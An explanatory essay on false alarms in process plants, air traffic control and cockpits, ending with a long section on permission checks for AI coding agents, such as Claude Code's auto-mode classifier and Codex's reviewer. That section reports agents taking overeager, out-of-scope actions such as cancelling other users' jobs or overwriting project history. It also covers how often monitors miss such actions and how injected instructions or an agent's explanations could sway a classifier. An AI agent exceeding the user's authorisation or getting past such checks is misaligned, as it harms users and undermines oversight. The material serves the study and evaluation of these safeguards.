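According to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, the numerical targets were based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the guides. Researchers tested the targets later.

*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports that operators filmed during simulator training needed about 49 seconds per alarm. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, they can handle about one alarm a minute, which matches EEMUA's limit of ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset.

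Experiments at Louisiana State University suggest that operators can handle more. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two of them, both on a pipeline simulator. Students responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. Professional operators then worked for an hour at each of several rates. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms per ten minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30, when alarms began to queue. They kept up with the important alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

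The operators in these tests had little to do except answer alarms, so the results are closer to an upper limit than a target. Instrumentation Tools cites a study in which operators who also had to make more than 14 control adjustments an hour were overloaded at 20 alarms an hour, or only about three per ten minutes. A cap on alarms is of little use unless it accounts for the operators' other work. The simulator also presented only 5% of alarms to the professionals as high priority. At Milford Haven, most alarms were presented as high priority, so the operators there could not have saved time in the same way.

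Many plants have had far more alarms than the targets allow. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended 144 alarms a day with typical figures of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Peaks reached 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes.

Reising and Montgomery found better results at 37 operator consoles, mainly in North American refineries and chemical plants. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes over a month. None kept every ten-minute period below ten alarms, and 24 had at least one period with more than 100. The two best consoles never exceeded 20 alarms in a period, but they may not have had a serious upset during the study.

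The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, compared with about 5 in an earlier HSE survey. The difference is weak evidence that alarm management works, because the two surveys covered different plants and companies tended to submit data from their better consoles. Reising and Montgomery also looked for features associated with low alarm rates. No single feature was strongly associated, a model combining several explained only about half of the variation, and they concluded that there is no "silver bullet". Counting alarms and late responses at the same console for several months before and after a change would give stronger evidence. The count should cover upsets, since quiet months are the easiest to improve.

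Plants with years of alarm records can also use them to recognize floods. One machine-learning approach adapts an algorithm that biologists use to find similar stretches of DNA. It compares the sequence of alarms in a new flood with sequences from past floods, allowing for small differences in order, and shows the operator the closest match and its cause. Other methods group alarms that usually occur together, so that a screen can show each group as a single line.

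This could save time with familiar faults, but a new combination of faults may look like an old one. At Milford Haven, the closest match might well have been an earlier storm, which would have drawn attention away from the valve. Software that groups related alarms under a heading the operator can open is therefore safer than software that removes them.

### Alerts that controllers don't act on

Air traffic control is a good place to test whether false alarms make professionals ignore true ones, because radar and voice recordings show what controllers did. In the United States, software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will soon be closer than the rules allow, and an altitude warning when an aircraft is too low for nearby terrain or obstacles.

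Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, examined 785 safety alerts for the Federal Aviation Administration. They listened to the recordings and counted a response if a controller told a pilot or another controller anything relevant, before or after the alert.

| Alert | Number | No response | Estimated share that were unnecessary |
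|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, between airports | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict, near airports | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Altitude, between airports | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Altitude, near airports | 132 | 61% | 87% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the agency's term for aircraft getting closer to each other or to an obstacle than the rules allow. Controllers had good reason not to respond to many of the alerts. Between airports, 52% of the aircraft in conflict alerts and 85% of those in altitude warnings were on flights with a special status, such as military flights in reserved airspace or training flights whose manoeuvres the controller had agreed to beforehand. Many other alerts ended too soon for a response to matter. A controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to recognize a problem, discuss it and change the aircraft's path, but 31% of conflict alerts between airports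 lasted 12 seconds or less.

When controllers did respond, about two thirds of the aircraft received the response before the alert. The last column of the table adds these cases to the unanswered ones. For conflicts between airports, the total is 62% plus two thirds of the remaining 38%, or about 87%.

The estimate is probably somewhat high, because an alert that comes after a controller has acted may still help confirm that the action is working, and an alert can be worth having even if the danger passes without any action. Allendoerfer and colleagues found no errors after 1,573 conflict alerts in a wider sample, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500, by the rule of thumb for samples with no errors.

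They warn that so many needless alerts could make controllers slower to respond to real ones, but they base this on research in other fields. They also cite a finding that people do better without an alert that is less than 70% reliable, and compare it with the 80% or more of alerts that were unnecessary. But the 80% is a share of alerts, while reliability in such experiments usually means the share of all cases that the system gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alert. Conflict alert systems give no alert for the great majority of aircraft pairs, so by that measure they would be far more than 70% reliable.

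### Looking for the cry-wolf effect in radar data

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested whether false alerts dull controllers' responses to true ones. They used radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to check whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long that took. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not miss more of the true ones or answer them later, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often.

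With only five facilities, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. If even the lowest rate of false alerts was enough to make controllers less attentive, all five facilities would look alike. Still, a strong cry-wolf effect like the one found in many experiments should have been visible.

The difference probably comes from what people know when an alert arrives. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiment, a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were on a conflicting path. The student pilots were busy with another task and needed the alert to know where to look. Controllers' main job is watching the traffic. They follow the same aircraft for minutes, know where each is going, and often spot a conflict before the software does. They can use that knowledge to judge an alert, so past false alerts matter less.

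Controllers also take time that experiments seldom allow. When a controller's first response was an instruction to change course, given after the conflict alert, the median delay was 88 seconds. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) explains that controllers sometimes wait for more information, which the usual form of signal detection theory doesn't cover. In a laboratory, the same delay would look like distrust of the alert. Waiting is sensible if the aircraft are still far apart, since an unneeded turn can create a new conflict elsewhere.

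Controllers may cope less well when they can't see a reason for an alert. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, a 2024 study of upper airspace in West Africa, found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. One cause was that the system combined mismatched aircraft positions from different sensors. About one alert a day is not a flood, but so few are true that controllers have almost no chance to learn that an alert can matter. The study also warns that if false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers may start to disregard those too.

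An alert can be hard to get rid of even when everyone knows its cause. In one of the American recordings, a pilot asks why flying the published approach sets off low-altitude alerts. The controller explains that somebody entered the wrong heights in the software's map of safe altitudes, that controllers have to pass on the warning anyway, and that the problem may never be fixed. Controllers can suppress alerts by hand, but this takes effort and they fear blame if something then goes wrong. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest a snooze function instead. A silenced alert would return if it were still active after, say, 20 seconds, or if the predicted loss of separation were now 45 seconds away instead of 75.

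### When pilots don't follow the instruction

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, which orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that pilots would start the manoeuvre within about five seconds. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that in radar data from the Boston area, only 13% of responses were as quick and as strong as the designers had assumed. In another 63%, pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in the remaining 24% they moved in the opposite direction.

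Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to follow the order. They may often have been right, since a pilot who can see the traffic has information that the system lacks. But a pilot can also be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its height. Ignoring the order is riskier than ignoring most alarms because the two aircraft's systems coordinate. If one tells its pilots to climb, the other tells its pilots to descend, so a pilot who descends when told to climb may fly into the path of the other aircraft as it follows its own order.

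In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Seconds later, the plane's collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. The crew followed the controller. The other aircraft, a cargo jet, was descending as its own TCAS had instructed, and the collision killed all 71 people on both planes. The airliner's crew had less than a minute to choose and no way to find out which instruction was right. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

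### Where people can live with false alarms

Air traffic controllers seem to cope with a share of false alerts that would be a serious problem in a cockpit, and three differences between the settings probably explain much of this. The first is whether the person can see why the alarm sounded. A controller can see at a glance that a conflict alert came from two military jets flying in formation, much as drivers in Lees and Lee's simulator could see that a car parking ahead had triggered some of the unneeded collision warnings they accepted.

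Checking is also quick for a controller, who already has both aircraft on the screen. A plant operator may have to open several displays to find out whether one alarm matters. In the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people checked most alarms even when 90% were false, but each check took only about eight seconds.

That works only if there is time to look, which depends on how many alarms arrive as well as how fast the danger develops. At one alarm every ten minutes, a refinery operator could spend a minute on each and use a tenth of the shift. At Milford Haven's rate, three more alarms would have arrived during an eight-second check.

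The comparison is rough, because controllers, pilots and plant operators also differ in training and in the consequences they face for a mistake, and none of these studies varied all three conditions in one workplace. Designers can still check whether people can see the reason for an alarm and have time to look before accepting a low threshold. If either is missing, showing people more alarms is unlikely to make them safer.

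## Permission checks for AI agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer to carry out a request, such as fixing a failing test. A few of its commands can do lasting harm, for example by deleting a shared database or publishing private code, so a permission check decides which commands run. Blocking a command counts as a hit if the command is dangerous and a false alarm if it is harmless.

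### When a person approves every action

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. The agent waits for an answer, so the user has time to check the request. Yet Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Users rejected the agent's plans much more often, 39% of the time.

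A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, just as a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are wrong. If only 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. The comparison with plans is only suggestive, because people can reject a plan just because it's a poor way to do the job.

Many users let Claude Code run commands without asking them first. By June 2026, about half of the people using it from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports, most often because the user had let everything run without asking. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not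 what it would do to the user's files.

A click on "allow" is a poor guide to what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work, and argues against treating it as permission for future actions.

### How auto mode works

In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. It works like this:

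1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because version control lets the user undo them.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. The classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the filter flags an action, the classifier goes through the same material again and reasons before it decides.
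4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Including the explanations and output also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted while trying to help.

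If nobody was there to take over after the third block, the original design ended the run. Under the current rules, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the action is still blocked but the agent keeps working. This lets the rest of a night's work continue, but it also gives an agent that has gone wrong more chances to do harm.

### What the second look changes

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real overeager actions. The last three columns of the table show what those rates would produce over 100,000 actions if 1 in 1,000 were dangerous.

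| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 93 | 8,492 | 1% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The slower check only re-examines actions the filter flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover misses, and the filter therefore has to err towards blocking. Adding the slower check still works better than raising the filter's threshold. On the equal-width model, the filter has a d′ of about 2.9, and raising its threshold enough to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% would make it miss about 41% of dangerous actions. Adding the slower check raises d′ to about 3.6.

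The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

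Even with both stages, about five blocks in six would be wrong under the assumed base rate. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, just 2% of blocks would be correct. Wrong blocks can therefore be mistaken for successes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block.

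### Why a wrong block can be cheap

Five false alarms out of six would wear out a nurse, but here the agent handles them. A wrong block usually causes only one retry, and the expected-cost rule justifies blocking on weaker evidence when false alarms do little harm. Suppose a dangerous action takes 1,000 minutes to repair (an invented figure). If every wrong block stopped an overnight job and wasted an hour, the check should block only when the probability of danger is above 5.7%. If the agent finds another way in one minute, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

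This makes the value of the second stage less clear. In the table, the second stage avoids about 8,100 wrong blocks but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. If a wrong block takes one minute to retry and a miss takes 1,000 minutes to repair, the fast filter would do slightly better alone.

If the check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, though, an agent would reach its twentieth wrong block after about 235 harmless actions, and the permission prompts would come back. At a rate of 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

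### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did nothing. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier caught 800 that the testers approved and missed 6 that they stopped. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, so these testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier.

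People stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same person over time. As with nurses and monitor alarms, the fall could reflect fatigue or a growing expectation that the next prompt will be harmless. Testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue from the session can't explain most of the failures.

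The study has weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the test. The testers worked in a practice environment with no code or customers to lose, and someone protecting a live database might check more carefully. With only one planted command, the study also can't show whether people become more careful after a near miss. It compares only hit rates, although the 0.4% false-alarm rate from real traffic suggests that the classifier doesn't just block almost everything.

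For routine prompts, a difference of 75 percentage points is too large for these problems to explain. But the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well an expert would review one important change.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 people from outside the software business. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging from the published differences between the groups, people who approved each action stopped about 60% of the overreaching ones, and automated review stopped about 54%. The groups were too small for that difference to mean much. But the contrast with 13.6% fits the prevalence effect, because there were only 18 prompts and more than a third of the actions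 deserved a refusal.

A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, stopping about 40% of the overreaching actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

### What happened in real sessions

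Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. As an invented example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about 6 harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7 with auto mode, so auto mode's advantage would disappear.

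### What critics accept and what they don't

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the planted commands. He worries more about outsiders hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. He wants more independent confirmation that Anthropic has dealt with this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

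Anthropic's main evidence on that threat comes from Trajectory Labs, an outside company that it paid to test 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission check, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent. The safety company Apollo Research ran another test with artificial attacks, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it.

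Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. In its March article, it said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

### OpenAI's design

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent needs to go outside it, a separate reviewer model decides whether to allow the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

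The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The 0.9% of real requests it refused may not all be false alarms, because users sometimes approve dangerous commands.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* sets a similar limit on repeated refusals. Codex stops its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Counting within a recent window makes more sense for long jobs than using a fixed total, because even a very accurate check will eventually reach a fixed total. OpenAI warns that the system offers no guarantee and never examines harmful actions inside the sandbox.

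### Independent tests on vague requests

Outside researchers have found far higher miss rates on requests that leave the limits of the task unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer where some jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the task's limits.

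Part of the problem was that edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, and these made up more than a third of the 253 actions. Some of the edited files recorded the test environment's jobs and stored data, so changing them could have the same effect as running a command. But even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous.

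*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of three products. The products' permission checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They blocked legitimate actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so no threshold could have separated the two. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help.

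The reason was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read, such as a rule against deleting other people's files. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits and had the products judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
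|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, as they do when a system gets better evidence. (Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the classifier didn't always give the same answer and there were only 24 actions.) When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none tried an out-of-scope action. However, the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, and real users will forget some limits. An agent could get some of the same benefit by asking one question about the limits before it starts.

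Some errors remained because the checks lacked relevant evidence. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the earlier output that shows who owns the job. Withholding that output protects the classifier from instructions hidden in it but leaves the classifier unable to check ownership. In Codex, by contrast, the reviewer sometimes correctly classified an action as unauthorized but still approved it because the likely harm was moderate.

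Another way to improve the evidence is to preview a command's effects. *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) describes a system that gives the approver a short report of these effects. In one test, the user asked for a database update that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it, but the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify a block. Typical approval time was about three seconds with or without the report.

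### Hard blocks and thresholds

A hard block, unlike a threshold, stops every action of a given kind, no matter how unlikely the action is to do harm. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes several kinds of rule that users and companies can set.

| Rule | What applies it | Effect of the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Ordinary software, before the classifier | None: the action never runs |
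| Ask | Ordinary software, before the classifier | A person must approve each time |
| Hard deny | The classifier | None: the classifier should always block |
| Soft deny | The classifier | The action can run if the user names it exactly |

Hard blocks suit actions where even a tiny chance of harm is too much, such as sending company secrets to an outside service. They also stop the action when someone has a good reason for it, which is acceptable if such cases are rare and a person can run the command instead.

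Hard deny rules and deny rules give different protection. A hard deny rule is a sentence that the classifier interprets, so the classifier can miss an action the rule covers. A deny rule doesn't depend on the classifier's judgement, but it blocks only the commands that match it, and an agent may reach the same result with another tool. An instruction in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", is weaker still, because the software can drop it when shortening a long conversation.

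Ask rules are a practical way to follow Anthropic's advice about high-stakes changes, but they work only if people read the prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes the untested hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as requests accumulate during a session. A team could reserve ask rules for a few actions, such as changes to a production database, and occasionally plant a harmless test prompt to see whether anyone stops it.
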